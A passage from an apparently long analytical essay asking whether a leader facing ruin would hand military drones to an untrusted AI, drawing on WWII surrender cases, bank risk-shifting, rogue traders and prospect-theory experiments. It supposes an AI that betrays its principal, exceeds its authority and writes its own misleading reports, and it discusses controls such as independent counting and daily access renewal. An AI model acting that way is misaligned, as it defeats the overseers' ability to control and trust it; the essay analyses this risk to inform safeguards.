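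Japan's leaders faced a similar decision in August 1945, after two atomic bombs and a Soviet declaration of war. The six men who directed the war split evenly, with three willing to surrender if the emperor kept his position. The other three also wanted to avoid or limit an occupation, and they wanted Japan to disarm its own troops and try its own war criminals, which might have protected some of those three. Emperor Hirohito sided with the first group and accepted terms that did not clearly guarantee his throne. In his broadcast to the nation, he warned that fighting on would lead to the "total extinction of human civilization" as well as the destruction of Japan.

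The objection depends on that kind of harm, but Hirohito was trying to persuade millions of people to stop fighting, so his speech is weak evidence of his motives. He also had a dynasty to preserve. Historians still dispute what led Japan to surrender. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa stresses the Soviet attack, which ended Japan's hope of Soviet mediation, while Sadao Asada stresses the bombs. Either shock would have made resistance look more hopeless as well as more damaging.

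The war minister, Korechika Anami, may be the closest match to the president. He had argued for holding out, but he obeyed the emperor and declined to join officers who attempted a coup, then killed himself. He gave up the gamble even though he did not intend to live with the result.

### Hitler's last orders and Gaddafi's last stand

On 18 March 1945, armaments minister Albert Speer warned Adolf Hitler that the German economy could hold out for only four to eight more weeks, according to The National WWII Museum's *Sealing the Third Reich's Downfall*. The next day, *Hitler's "Scorched Earth" Decree (Nero Decree)* (Hitler, 1945) ordered the destruction of any transport, communications, industry and supplies in Germany that the enemy might use.

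Ten days later, Speer wrote to Hitler about what Hitler had said on the evening of the 18th. By Speer's account, Hitler had said that if the war was lost, the nation would be lost too. He had also said there was no reason to preserve what people would need to survive, because the good ones were already dead and the future belonged to the stronger nation in the east. If so, Hitler is a clear example of a leader who thought his people were doomed and deserved it.

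The order gives only a military reason, to weaken the enemy. The other motive comes from Speer's letter to Hitler, in which Speer added the words "unless I have misunderstood you". The letter later became an exhibit in Speer's defence at Nuremberg, and the museum warns against treating him as a hero, since he was heavily involved in the use of slave labour. But Hitler knew what he himself had said that evening, so Speer probably did not invent the whole conversation when writing to him.

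Historians disagree about why Germany fought on. Ian Kershaw argues that Hitler preferred a heroic defeat to any surrender and had enough power to drag the country down with him, an explanation the reviewer in The Independent's *The End* found convincing. Others blame the Allies for demanding unconditional surrender, but Kershaw thinks this mattered less than many have argued, according to HistoryNet. London Review of Books' *Into Dust* suggests that Germany might have sued for peace well before May under Hermann Göring or Heinrich Himmler. Some Germans also hoped that "wonder-weapons" would rescue them, as Gresham College's *The Fall of the Third Reich, 1944-45* notes. A losing president could easily come to see an AI as the same kind of rescue.

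Hitler's order largely failed because other people had to carry it out. By the end of March, Speer had persuaded Hitler to give him sole authority over the demolitions, although Hitler realised that Speer would almost certainly obstruct them. In trial testimony held by Harvard Law School Library (1946), Speer also said he had planned in February to kill Hitler with poison gas, because Hitler clearly meant to continue the war at all costs. If an obedient AI had been running the railways and factories, Hitler would not have needed Speer's cooperation.

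Muammar Gaddafi's motives in 2011 are harder to establish. Krcmaric's explanation is that he feared prosecution abroad, but the timing raises some doubt about this. On 22 February, four days before the United Nations Security Council referred Libya to the International Criminal Court, Gaddafi vowed on television to die a martyr in the country. The vow may have been bluster, but if he meant it, he preferred death at home to a comfortable exile, and no offer of sanctuary was likely to persuade him to leave. His conduct fits two explanations: he may have cared little about the Libyans who died in the following months, or he may have expected to win.

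### Family, legacy and faith

Even a leader who can't imagine 8 billion deaths can easily imagine the death of one person. If a betrayal by the AI would kill the president's daughter, who would otherwise survive the war, the president should refuse the gamble if she cares more than a fifth as much about her daughter as about herself. But if the enemy would kill the daughter too, the president's love for her is a reason to accept. Having children does not guarantee restraint. Joseph and Magda Goebbels killed their six children in Hitler's bunker, and Magda wrote that the world after National Socialism would not be worth living in.

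Concern for legacy can also make a doomed leader either more or less willing to empower an untrusted AI. Lee wanted a dignified end, and he got it by surrendering. *Into Dust* describes how some leading Nazis saw suicide as a heroic example for future Germans. A leader who wants to be remembered should be especially wary of anything that might leave nobody alive to remember her. But if she expects that a betrayal by the AI wouldn't cause extinction, she may prefer to be remembered as someone who tried everything.

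Religious belief could make the gamble less attractive. A president who expects God to judge her for the deaths she causes still has something to lose after her execution. If she sees her execution as martyrdom, it is no longer close to the worst outcome she can imagine, so she has less reason to gamble. But a president who is certain that God will give her victory may overrate her chance of rescue. Lee prayed for God's blessing on his men in his farewell order, but that doesn't show that his faith determined his choices.

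Most of the evidence for these motives consists of speeches, letters and memoirs, whose writers usually wanted to look honourable. It can show which reasons leaders thought other people would respect, but it is much less reliable for judging whether those reasons affected the leaders' decisions.

### Old, ill and outgoing leaders

The weighted condition suggests that an old or dying leader would not be especially reckless, because although she has less to lose, she also has less to gain by putting everyone else in danger. If the president has a fatal illness and rescue is worth only 10 to her instead of 100, the gamble is worth 1 instead of 10. She should then refuse it if she gives each stranger a weight above one in 400 billion.

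Research on leaders' age gives conflicting results. Horowitz and Stam, in *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations*, studied more than 100,000 pairs of states between 1875 and 2002 and found that older leaders were generally more likely to start and escalate military disputes. The pattern reversed in personalist regimes, where one person dominates the government. Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager (2023), in *Leader age and international conflict*, studied close democratic elections between candidates of very different ages, where the outcome was nearly random. When the older candidate won, the country was much less likely to enter a military conflict.

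The second design is more convincing for democracies, because voters may prefer older leaders when they already expect trouble. But it doesn't cover dictators, and most of the older candidates presumably expected to live for years. Very old rulers are fairly common. In 2026, Pew Research Center found that 16 of 186 national leaders were older than President Donald Trump, who was about to turn 80.

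Illness is closer to the president's situation, but few researchers have studied it. In *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018) traced the cause of death of 1,048 leaders who died within ten years of leaving office, and attributed 446 of the deaths to chronic disease. They found that leaders close to death from a chronic illness were more likely to lose power, especially in autocracies, because supporters desert a ruler who cannot reward them for much longer. Economic growth also rose under these leaders, and the researchers think this was because the leaders were spending more to keep their supporters. The study did not test whether ill leaders take bigger risks, but its results suggest that illness can bring on a coup and so put an otherwise safe ruler in danger of prison or execution.

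The University of Otago reports that eight of 51 deceased leaders of nuclear-armed states died of chronic disease while still in office. None of the eight used nuclear weapons before dying, so dying does not seem to make leaders want to destroy the world. But a nuclear strike could not have cured them, whereas empowering the AI might save the president.

Leaders in their final term have less to fear from voters, and the research on them conflicts too.

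| Study | What it found about leaders who cannot run again |
|---|---|
| Zeigler, Pierskalla and Mazumder (2013), in *War and the Reelection Motive* | In 48 democracies with term limits, they started more conflicts |
| *Democratic peace and electoral accountability* | Democracies whose leaders faced binding limits were as prone to conflict as autocracies |
| Carter and Nordstrom (2017), in *Term Limits, Leader Preferences, and Interstate Conflict* | They started fewer conflicts on average, a result that held for doves but not for hawks |

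The difference between doves and hawks suggests that when voters lose control over a leader, her own preferences matter more. But almost all of these leaders could expect to leave office safely. The working paper *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset* (Valenzuela Correa and Smith, 2025) comes closer to the argument from ruin, although the leaders it studies risk losing their jobs rather than their lives. It concludes that democratic leaders generally avoid disputes unless they face an unusually high risk of removal, in which case they risk a dispute in the hope of staying in office ("gambling for resurrection").

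### Who is still in power at the end

Leaders are an unusual group of people. Someone who took power through a coup or a rebellion has already accepted a serious risk of dying, and probably accepted other people's deaths too. Horowitz and Stam (2012) argue in *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders* that a leader's military past affects her choices in office. Reaching high office may also require unusual ambition, which would make rescue matter more to leaders than to most people.

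A losing war can further select for leaders who care only about themselves, because those who care about others tend to stop sooner. Suppose that 90 out of 100 leaders care enough about others to prefer almost any settlement to more bloodshed, and the other ten care only about themselves. Before the final weeks, 81 of the first group and two of the second have settled, resigned or fled. That leaves nine of the first and eight of the second, so almost half of those still fighting care only about themselves, compared with a tenth at the start. The numbers are invented, but the effect is likely to be real wherever leaders had a chance to stop earlier. If the president has already refused terms that would have spared her people at some cost to herself, her neighbours should not count on her concern for strangers to hold her back.

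## Evidence from finance: insolvent banks, distressed firms and rogue traders

Finance offers the best-measured tests of whether people gamble when further losses would fall on someone else. A company's accounts show fairly precisely what its owners stand to lose and who pays if it fails, whereas nobody can measure how much a besieged leader cares about strangers.

Most companies have limited liability, so shareholders can lose only what they invested. If the company cannot pay its debts, its lenders bear the rest of the loss. *Outside options and risk attitude* (2025) quotes Adam Smith's 1776 complaint that this protection led many people who would never have risked their fortunes in a private partnership to become "adventurers in joint stock companies".

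Suppose a company has $80 million in cash and must repay $100 million next year. It could spend the cash on a project with a 30 percent chance of paying $150 million and a 70 percent chance of paying $20 million.

| Who gets what ($ million) | Keep the cash | Project succeeds | Project fails | Average from the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders | 80 | 100 | 20 | 44 |
| Owners | 0 | 50 | 0 | 15 |
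| Total | 80 | 150 | 20 | 59 |

On average, the project loses $21 million, but the owners gain $15 million because the lenders lose $36 million. If the company had $200 million in cash and the same debt, the owners would have $100 million without the project and an average of $79 million with it, so they would reject it.

Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave an early account of this conflict in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). Later economists often explain it by comparing shares to a call option, the right to buy something at a fixed price. The holder buys if the thing turns out to be worth more than that price, and otherwise walks away. Shareholders can likewise keep the company by paying off its debts, or leave it to the lenders. Wider swings in the company's value help them because they gain from good outcomes and can walk away from bad ones, however large the losses.

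*Outside options and risk attitude* proves a general version of Smith's point that a fallback encourages people to take more risk. An offer of exile therefore restrains the president only if she loses it by enlisting the AI. If she could still flee after a betrayal, she would be no worse off than if she left now, so she should enlist the AI whatever the odds. A country that wants to keep her from gambling should withdraw its offer once she hands over her drones.

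### Gambling or looting in the savings and loan crisis

Private lenders can anticipate this problem and demand higher interest or stricter terms. Akerlof and Romer (*Looting*, 1993) point out that a government can keep lending on bad terms for much longer because it can raise taxes to cover its losses. This is roughly what happened with the thrifts that Kane called zombies.

By 1980, the thrifts' debts exceeded the value of their assets by more than $100 billion. The government relaxed the rules instead of paying to close the thrifts. By January 1982, a thrift needed equity (its assets minus its debts) worth only 3 percent of its assets, down from 5 percent, and new thrifts had 20 years to reach that level. Congress also removed the limits on the interest thrifts could pay, so a thrift could attract as many government-insured deposits as it liked.

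The usual explanation for what followed is that insolvent thrifts gambled for resurrection, but Akerlof and Romer concluded that many owners were looting their thrifts. An owner hoping for a lucky win would still want borrowers who might repay, yet many thrifts kept few records, did not check what applicants told them and sometimes did not ask for an application form.

In their model, a thrift is worth *V*, and its owners can pay themselves at most *M* before regulators stop them. The owners do best by running the thrift well if *M* is less than *V*, and by taking *M* and letting the thrift fail if *M* is greater. For example, the owners of a thrift worth $10 million might be able to take out $15 million by first buying assets that look profitable but will eventually lose $50 million. They would do it for the extra $5 million, since the insurer would bear the loss.

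Empire Savings and Loan in Texas shows how this could work. Developers and thrift owners sold parcels of land to each other at rising prices, and a friendly appraiser used those sales to justify large loans. Each loan included money to pay its own interest for several years, so the thrift could report high profits on a worthless project. Empire eventually paid finder's fees to anyone who brought in a new "developer".

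The harm spread to honest developers outside the scheme, who took rising land prices in Dallas as a sign of real demand. In Akerlof and Romer's model of the boom, if nine-tenths of developers judge demand from prices, a given amount of looting moves prices ten times as much as it would if all developers knew the truth. In 1986, 32 percent of office space in Dallas and Fort Worth was empty, but builders still added about 14 million square feet.

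The whole crisis cost about $140 billion in 1993 dollars. Akerlof and Romer estimated that it would have cost just under $60 billion if every thrift had behaved like the mutuals, which belonged to their depositors and gave managers little reason to gamble or loot. Between 1983 and 1988, 27 percent of thrifts with shareholders failed, compared with 8 percent of mutuals. Akerlof and Romer also found that cleaning up the thrifts with the strongest evidence of fraud cost $54 billion, but this is a very rough measure of losses from looting because it includes losses from gambling and perhaps some left over from the 1970s.

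The difference between gambling and looting matters for the argument from ruin because a looter doesn't need to be facing ruin. In the model, owners of a healthy thrift will bankrupt it if they can take out more than it is worth. Some of the $80 billion gap may therefore reflect opportunity rather than desperation. Sabotaging the AI would also be less likely to stop looters, because a general who sells it access to the drones for a fortune and a flight abroad gains whether or not the AI wins the war.

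### Losses that banks hid

An insolvent bank can also hide its position without making new bets. In an example from Akerlof and Romer, accounting rules help a thrift do this when it takes over a failed rival whose deposits exceed the market value of its mortgages by $800 million. The rules let the thrift count the $800 million shortfall as an asset called goodwill and write it off over 40 years. They also let it book the gap between the mortgages' face value and their lower market value as income over about seven years. The takeover costs the thrift $80 million a year, but its accounts show enough extra profit for it to pay out another $43 million a year in dividends. Thrifts booked $15 billion of goodwill in 1982.

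Japan's banks hid losses on a larger scale after share and land prices collapsed in the early 1990s. If a bank stopped lending to a failing company, the company would default and the bank would have to report the loss, which could take its capital below the legal minimum. If the bank instead lent the company enough to pay the interest on its old loans, the debt still looked sound. In *Unnatural Selection* (2005), Joe Peek and Eric Rosengren found that Japanese companies in worse condition were more likely to get additional bank credit, especially from banks whose capital was close to the minimum.

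In *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* (2008), Ricardo Caballero, Takeo Hoshi and Anil Kashyap identified "zombies", companies that banks were keeping alive, by looking for those paying less interest than even the safest borrowers normally would. They estimated that about 30 percent of the listed companies in their sample were zombies in the early 2000s, up from between 5 and 15 percent before 1993. Healthy companies in industries with many zombies invested less and hired fewer people.

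The Japanese banks were buying time, in some cases hoping that the economy would recover. This is weaker evidence for the president's gamble than it may seem, because a bank can lend a little more to a familiar customer without wanting to take large risks. But it does suggest that people close to insolvency will accept growing losses for others to postpone their own. A government could similarly hide how badly a war is going, and by the time its generals learned the truth, the AI might be the only option left.

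### Distressed banks that became more careful

The idea that failing banks gamble has been standard in economics for decades. Slides for *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* quote a description of gambling and related behaviour as "typical" of banks in distress. The paper tests this idea on nearly all American commercial banks in two ten-year periods that each included a crisis, 1985–1994 and 2005–2014.

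Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2020), in *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?*, called a bank distressed if it was in the lowest tenth on both equity as a share of assets and Z-score. The Z-score estimates how large a loss would wipe out a bank's equity, as a multiple of the typical swing in its earnings. About 2 percent of all banks failed within three years, and distress raised that risk by roughly 20 percentage points.

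In the first period, these banks shrank their assets by about 8 percent and their deposits by about 9 percent over the following year, compared with healthy banks. They also cut dividends by about a quarter and slightly lowered the interest they offered depositors. Their Z-scores more than doubled, which means they became safer. If they had been gambling, they should have borrowed more and bought riskier assets. The results were similar in the second period, although distressed banks raised less new equity during the 2008 crisis.

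Ben-David and colleagues also checked whether they had missed banks that gambled, failed and dropped out of the data. Banks that later failed mostly shrank too, often by more than the survivors. In the first period, however, they paid higher deposit rates than other distressed banks. This fits the older account, since banks might raise rates to attract money for a last gamble.

These results count against the idea that financial trouble usually makes banks reckless. But most of these banks were not close to ruin in the president's sense. A bank with equity worth 6 percent of its assets could rank in the lowest tenth in the first period, as could one with 7.6 percent in the second, and most distressed banks survived. Their owners still had something to lose, so the lottery model also predicts caution for many of them. The study covers commercial banks rather than thrifts, and its measures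 depend on what banks reported, so a bank making a large hidden bet could look very safe until the bet failed.

Ordinary companies borrow less than banks, so their owners usually have more to lose. Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, used outside events that changed firms' indebtedness as a natural experiment. Firms approaching distress chose less risky investments, especially if they had short-term debt, bank loans or strict loan conditions.

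In *Risk Shifting versus Risk Management*, Rauh (2009) found that companies with weak credit ratings and poorly funded pensions held more cash and government debt in their pension funds, while strong companies held more shares. Individual companies also tended to move towards safer assets as their position worsened. Failing companies might have been expected to take more risk, because a federal insurer takes over the pension fund when an American company goes bankrupt with too little in it, and the Federal Reserve Board notes that taxpayers may ultimately bear much of the risk. Rauh concluded that avoiding costly financial distress mattered considerably more than shifting risk onto others.

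Other researchers have found some gambling. *Risk shifting in pension investment* argues that risk-shifting pays only if the company is in distress and its pension fund is severely short of money, and reports evidence of it in such cases. The effect was weaker in Britain, where riskier schemes pay higher insurance premiums. *Empirical Evidence on Corporate Risk‐Shifting* found that companies' operations became riskier after they issued debt, particularly if they had low credit ratings. Both results suggest that gambling is concentrated among companies in the worst condition, as the lottery model predicts.

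A bank with enough bad loans can fail even if its managers behave cautiously in its final months, so bankruptcy after a bad year does not show that managers gambled. ABA Banking Journal's *Study* (2026) reports that economists at the Federal Reserve and MIT examined more than 150 years of American data and concluded that weak fundamentals were the main cause of bank failures.

### What holds them back

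Regulators can remove a failing bank's chance to gamble, but nobody has similar powers over a head of state at war. A 1991 law required American regulators to step in before a failing bank ran out of equity. Ben-David and colleagues found that distressed banks then rebuilt their equity more than 50 percent faster than before, but the improvement had disappeared by the second period they studied, for reasons they could not explain.

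Lenders can also restrain a firm, especially one that must renew its loans often. A firm that has to do so every few months cannot easily bet everything on one project, which may explain Gilje's results. A company hosting the president's AI could similarly restrain her by renewing her access one day at a time.

Managers have their own reasons to be careful. A chief executive often loses her job if the company goes bankrupt, and much of what she knows may be useless to another employer. Kane thought managers of dying thrifts had little more to lose, but many managers of firms in milder trouble still have something to lose. Shareholders with many investments can afford to lose one, so they may want more risk than the managers do.

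Some firms are also careful because they have a realistic chance of recovery. Ben-David and colleagues cite a study of Italian banks whose profits had collapsed. It found that about a third recovered, and that these were the ones that cut lending to their riskiest borrowers. The president would be far less willing to accept an untrusted AI if an honest assessment gave her a one-in-three chance of surviving by ordinary means.

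Barik and Chakrabarty (2025), in *Can Limited Liability Increase Stability for Banks*, modelled a bank that adjusts its investments continuously and found that it held fewer risky assets with limited liability than without it. Their solution relies on approximating the bank's payoff, so the result is a reason to doubt the simplest theory, that limited liability leads to more risk, but it is not evidence of what real banks do.

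### Nick Leeson at Barings

Averages across thousands of banks can hide the few people who do gamble. Nick Leeson worked in Singapore for the British bank Barings, trading futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. In July 1992 he opened account 88888, supposedly for minor trading errors, and used it to hide losses from managers in London. In its 1995 report on the collapse of Barings, the Bank of England's Board of Banking Supervision traced how the losses grew.

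| Date | Total hidden losses |
|---|---|
| End of 1992 | £2 million |
| End of 1993 | £23 million |
| End of 1994 | £208 million |
| 27 February 1995 | £827 million |

To cover the losses, Leeson sold options on Japan's Nikkei share index. This brought in cash immediately, but he would owe large sums if the index moved far in either direction. On 17 January 1995 an earthquake struck Kobe, and the index fell sharply over the following days. Leeson bought huge numbers of futures that would pay off if it recovered. The index kept falling, and three-quarters of the total loss came in the last eight weeks before Barings collapsed. The Dutch bank ING bought Barings for £1, and a court in Singapore sentenced Leeson to six and a half years in prison.

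Nick Leeson could hide such large losses at Barings because he ran both the trading and the office that recorded and settled the trades. The bank's internal auditors warned about this in 1994 and recommended splitting the jobs, but managers did not split them in time. They believed he had made about £28 million that year, when he had lost £185 million. London kept sending him cash for his trades without properly checking what it was for.

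Like the president, Leeson already faced ruin by the end of 1994. He could expect to lose his career and probably his freedom if anyone found the account. Losing another £600 million would not make his own fate four times worse, but winning back what he had already lost might let him escape. Early on, when the hidden loss was £2 million, he might have lost only his job by confessing, but he kept concealing the losses, which helped to create the ruin he later faced.

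### Jérôme Kerviel at Société Générale

Jérôme Kerviel's case fits the argument from ruin less well. He was a junior trader at the French bank Société Générale whose job was to make small profits from price differences while keeping his bets balanced. In 2007 he secretly built up around €30 billion in bets that share prices would fall. By mid-year he had a hidden loss of more than €2 billion. Markets then fell, and he finished the year with a hidden gain of about €1.4 billion.

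He could have closed his positions at that point. Instead, in the first weeks of January 2008, he bet about €49 billion that European shares would rise, more than the bank's stock market value. The bank discovered the positions on the weekend of 19 January and sold them over the next three days as markets fell. It lost €6.4 billion on them, or €4.9 billion after subtracting his earlier gain.

Kerviel's largest bet therefore came when he was ahead. He may still have felt trapped, because he could not report the gain without revealing how he had made it. But his success could also have made him overconfident, in which case he would have bet as heavily without fearing ruin.

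*Mission Green*, a 2008 report by the bank's own inspectors, describes how he hid the bets. He entered fictitious trades that appeared to cancel out the real ones, then deleted or replaced them before anyone confirmed them. He had worked in the department that processed trades, so he knew when the checks took place. Staff raised more than 70 alerts but generally accepted his explanations. His desk had no permanent manager for over two months in early 2007.

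The bank had an interest in portraying him as a lone fraudster, and Kerviel said his superiors had tolerated his bets while they were profitable. A court convicted him in 2010 and ordered him to repay the full €4.9 billion. In 2016 an appeal court reduced this to €1 million, partly because the bank's failings had contributed to the loss.

Inquiries like these cover only people who were caught. A trader who hides a loss, doubles his bet, wins and closes the account may go unnoticed, as Kerviel might have if he had stopped at the end of 2007. The two cases show how hidden bets can grow, but we can't infer from them how many traders in trouble make such bets or how often the bets succeed.

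### From hidden trades to hidden deals with an AI

As in these cases, the president's own losses from a bargain with the AI would be limited, and she might be able to conceal what she is doing from people who would stop her. Leeson both traded and kept the books, which suggests a danger in letting the AI both command the drones and write the reports about them. The president could reduce this risk by having officers who do not depend on the AI count the drones and check their orders.

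Secrecy would help her at first, but it would also keep her allies from warning her that the AI was exceeding its authority. If she had broken the law to enlist it, she would have a strong reason to hide its early failures, much as Leeson hid his.

Her bargain would unfold very differently from trading. Leeson and Kerviel made many bets and could have stopped after any of them. Kuszmaul (2026), in *With Leverage, the Gambler is Not the One Who Gets Ruined*, shows how much this difference can matter. In his model, a company makes bets that neither gain nor lose money on average, and can risk up to ten times what it owns by borrowing. It aims to multiply its money by 1,000 before it goes bankrupt. A single bet would succeed about 1 percent of the time. Repeatedly trying to double its money would succeed about 39 percent of the time, and a long series of tiny bets about 50 percent.

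The best strategy succeeds with probability *m*<sup>−1/*L*</sup>, where *m* is how many times the company wants to multiply its money and *L* is how many times its own money it can risk. Small bets work better because each win gives the company more to borrow against. But if the company fails when *L* is 10, it can still owe its lenders nine times what it owned just before the last bet.

The president cannot copy this strategy if the AI needs most of her army at once. A leader with more time could give an AI slightly more authority after each success, but a long run of good results can look like proof of safety when a rare but enormous loss has not happened yet. Lehman Brothers multiplied its shareholders' equity by about eight between 1995 and its bankruptcy in 2008. Kuszmaul calculates that a company risking 20 times its own money could do this about 90 percent of the time without any skill.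 He stresses that this is a toy model, and some of Lehman's growth came from selling new shares.

Another difference is that the government insured deposits, so depositors at a zombie thrift had little reason to withdraw their money. The president's soldiers have no such guarantee, and they might desert if they learned that an untrusted AI was in command. They therefore have more reason to restrain her than depositors had to restrain the thrifts, and she has more reason to keep the bargain secret.

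Liability for accidents may also do little to restrain a struggling AI company. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) distinguishes companies that fear bankruptcy because they make too little profit from those that fear it because an accident could lead to huge claims. The first group has less reason to spend on safety. Companies with low profit margins tend to have less safe products or more workplace injuries, although some may be unable to afford better precautions. An AI company running out of cash could be in the first group.

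Banks also had a way to end the bets once they found them. Société Générale sold Kerviel's positions in three days, at a heavy loss, and Barings' creditors could at least add up what Leeson had lost. By contrast, if the president's officers discovered that the AI was disobeying her, they would have to take the drones back by force.

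## Experiments on risk-taking after losses

Nick Leeson may have kept betting at Barings because he calculated that he had little more to lose, or because he couldn't accept what he had already lost. His trading records would look much the same either way. Experimenters can separate these explanations by giving people identical options and changing only how the options are described or what happened beforehand. If people then choose differently, the lottery model can't fully explain their behaviour.

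### Judging outcomes as gains or losses

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory, an account of how people actually choose between risky options. Its central idea is that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, often what they have now or expected to have. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) give the example of a $20 bet on a coin toss. Standard theory treats this as a choice between different levels of total wealth, but most people just think about winning or losing $20.

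The magazine Financial Advisor reprints one of the 1979 problems. One group imagined receiving $1,000, then chose between another $500 for certain and a 50 percent chance of another $1,000. A second group imagined receiving $2,000, then chose between losing $500 for certain and a 50 percent chance of losing $1,000. Both groups were choosing between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000. But 84 percent of the first group took the certain amount, while 69 percent of the second group gambled.

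Kahneman and Tversky called this switch, from caution over gains to risk-taking over losses, the reflection effect. They explained it by supposing that each additional dollar lost hurts a little less than the one before. Losing $1,000 is then less than twice as bad as losing $500, so a 50% chance of losing $1,000 seems better than losing $500 for certain.

In 2019, researchers put 17 of the original problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The combined answers matched the 1979 results on 15 of the 16 problems where people had originally shown a clear preference, and the difference between the $1,000 and $2,000 versions appeared in every country. But most of the effects were smaller than in 1979, and the reflection effect was the least reliable, appearing in 73 percent of the tests. For example, people split about evenly between a 20 percent chance of losing 4,000 and a 25 percent chance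 of losing 3,000. The money was imaginary, although Tversky and Kahneman (1992) report that experiments with real payments had confirmed the main findings.

People may also take more risks when the losses fall on others. In another well-known problem, a disease threatens 600 people. Participants chose between letting 400 people die for certain and taking a gamble with a two-in-three chance that all 600 would die and a one-in-three chance that no one would. 78 percent chose the gamble. The president's choice is different because she would be endangering strangers to save herself, while the participants were trying to help people who were already in danger.

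Reference points could matter most for a leader who is losing but not doomed. Suppose a leader could go into exile, which she values at 40, but compares everything with her old position, worth 80. The AI would either restore that position or betray her, leaving her with 0. On the lottery model, she should refuse if the chance of betrayal is above 50 percent. But suppose losses hurt in proportion to the square root of their size. Exile, a loss of 40, then hurts by about 6.3, and betrayal, a loss of 80, by about 8.9, so she would accept up to a 71 percent chance of betrayal.

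If she came to see exile as her starting point, she would be more careful than the lottery model recommends. Regaining office would be a gain of 40 and betrayal a loss of 40. If losses affected her twice as much as equal gains, she would accept at most a 33 percent chance of betrayal. This makes no difference for the president who expects execution and thinks betrayal no worse, because she should accept any odds anyway.

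### Trying to get back to even

In *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even* (1990), Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson report experiments with real money in which people who had lost were especially attracted to bets that could bring them back to where they started, a pattern called the break-even effect. People who had won also took more risks, as if they were betting with the casino's money.

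The break-even effect suggests that an AI's appeal could depend on the kind of help it offers. A president who has lost half her country might be more drawn to an AI that could win it all back than to one that could only hold the current front line, even if the second was safer. Nobody seems to have tested this with leaders, but gamblers face a similar choice. Someone losing at the races can break even with a small bet on a horse at long odds.

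Most laboratory experiments involve small sums, but Post, van den Assem and colleagues analysed a television game with very large prizes in *Deal or No Deal?* (2008). In the Dutch version, a contestant picks one of 26 closed briefcases holding prizes from €0.01 to €5 million. She then opens others, which reveals prizes she has not won, and after each round a "banker" offers her a guaranteed sum to stop. The average prize was about €400,000 in the Netherlands, €100,000 in the United States and €25,000 in Germany.

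Among the 151 contestants, those who had opened the briefcases with the largest prizes, and so had much less left to play for, became more willing to reject the banker's offers, as did those who had been unusually lucky. Unlucky contestants might gamble more simply because they were now playing for less money, which need not be a bias. Post and his co-authors therefore compared the three countries and had students play for prizes that differed by a factor of ten. The size of the prizes at the start affected choices much less than how the game had gone since. Post and his co-authors still caution that a more unusual version of standard theory might fit the choices, and they do not claim to have proved prospect theory.

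The banker also offered losing contestants a larger share of their average remaining prize. The researchers suggest the producers may have understood that losers were harder to tempt. If leaders behave the same way, a country may have to offer a losing president more to accept exile than the lottery model implies.

These contestants were far from ruin, since they lost only prizes they had hoped to win, not their own money. Winners took more risks too, which suggests that a leader might also be reckless with an AI after a run of victories.

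### Losses that people have not yet accepted

Other experiments found that people became more careful after losing. Imas (2016), in *The Realization Effect*, argues that the response to a loss depends on whether it is still on paper or has been "realised", meaning that the money has changed hands. In his first experiment, people made four bets. After the third, some of those who had lost handed the cash to the experimenter, while others only heard how much they had left. Those who had handed over cash then bet less, and the others bet more.

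The two groups had lost the same amount and faced the same odds, so this result is hard to explain as rational gambling. It fits Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 remark that people who have not made peace with their losses may accept gambles they would otherwise refuse.

But the effect is fragile. *Closing a mental account* (Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber, 2020) repeated the experiment with 203 people, who could bet up to €2 on each roll of a die. One number out of six paid seven times the stake. After losses, the average gap between the groups was 16 cents, compared with 38 cents in the original, and was not statistically significant. People who had lost only on paper did not raise their bets.

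Merkle and his colleagues then tested 304 people on bets that did not combine a small chance of a large win with a likely small loss. They found no significant difference in risk-taking after realised and paper losses. Nielsen (2019), in *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes*, used bets with a small chance of a large loss. She found that people took less risk after losing, and it made little difference whether the loss was realised or on paper.

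A long shot may be necessary because it offers a way to win everything back at once. The president's bargain is such a long shot if rescue is unlikely and betrayal would be little worse for her than defeat. For a secure leader, the same bargain would be closer to Nielsen's bets, with a likely modest benefit and a small chance of catastrophe. These experiments give little reason to think he would accept an untrusted AI to make up for a setback.

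*A Clean Slate* (Zhang, Imas and Clark, 2024) describes a study of a Swiss casino where visitors took more risk after losses during a visit but less on their next visit. In the paper's own experiment, 689 gamblers made nine bets in a row. After the sixth, about half went through the steps of withdrawing their remaining money and moving it to another website. This led people without gambling problems to bet less but had no significant effect on those with gambling problems or at risk of them. If leaders who rose to power by taking risks resemble the second group, accepting a loss may do little to make them more cautious.

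Territory lost in a war is a paper loss until someone signs a peace treaty. A treaty that gives up two provinces might therefore make a president less eager to win them back. It could not have the same effect on a president who expects to hang, because she can't settle the loss of her own life and start again.

There is also evidence that people plan how they will respond to wins and losses, then depart from those plans and leave themselves significantly worse off. A president may therefore sincerely plan to give an AI power in stages and stop before it can overpower her, but exceed that limit after the next defeat.

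### When people cannot meet their needs

Researchers have long disagreed about whether poverty makes people cautious or reckless. Under the desperation-threshold model, it can do either, depending on whether people can still meet their basic needs. De Courson and colleagues tested the model with a survey in Britain and France, and the answers fitted it only when the researchers measured security by how secure people felt.

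Suppose someone needs 50 units to get by and can bet 20 units on a coin toss. If she has 60, losing would leave her with 40, so she should refuse. If she has 40, she already can't get by, and the bet gives her an even chance of reaching 60. She should accept it if falling to 20 would be little worse than staying at 40.

The idea comes from biology, where models of animals searching for food often include a point below which they starve. *Why is violence high and persistent in deprived communities?* applies it to people, and argues that their threshold can include social needs such as respect as well as food. A leader who could live comfortably in exile might therefore still find life without power unbearable. *Why do inequality and deprivation produce high crime and low trust?* cites games in which players earned nothing unless they reached a certain level, and took more risks when they were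 in danger of falling short. The paper acknowledges that these games show that people understand thresholds when they meet them, but don't show how common such thresholds are in real life.

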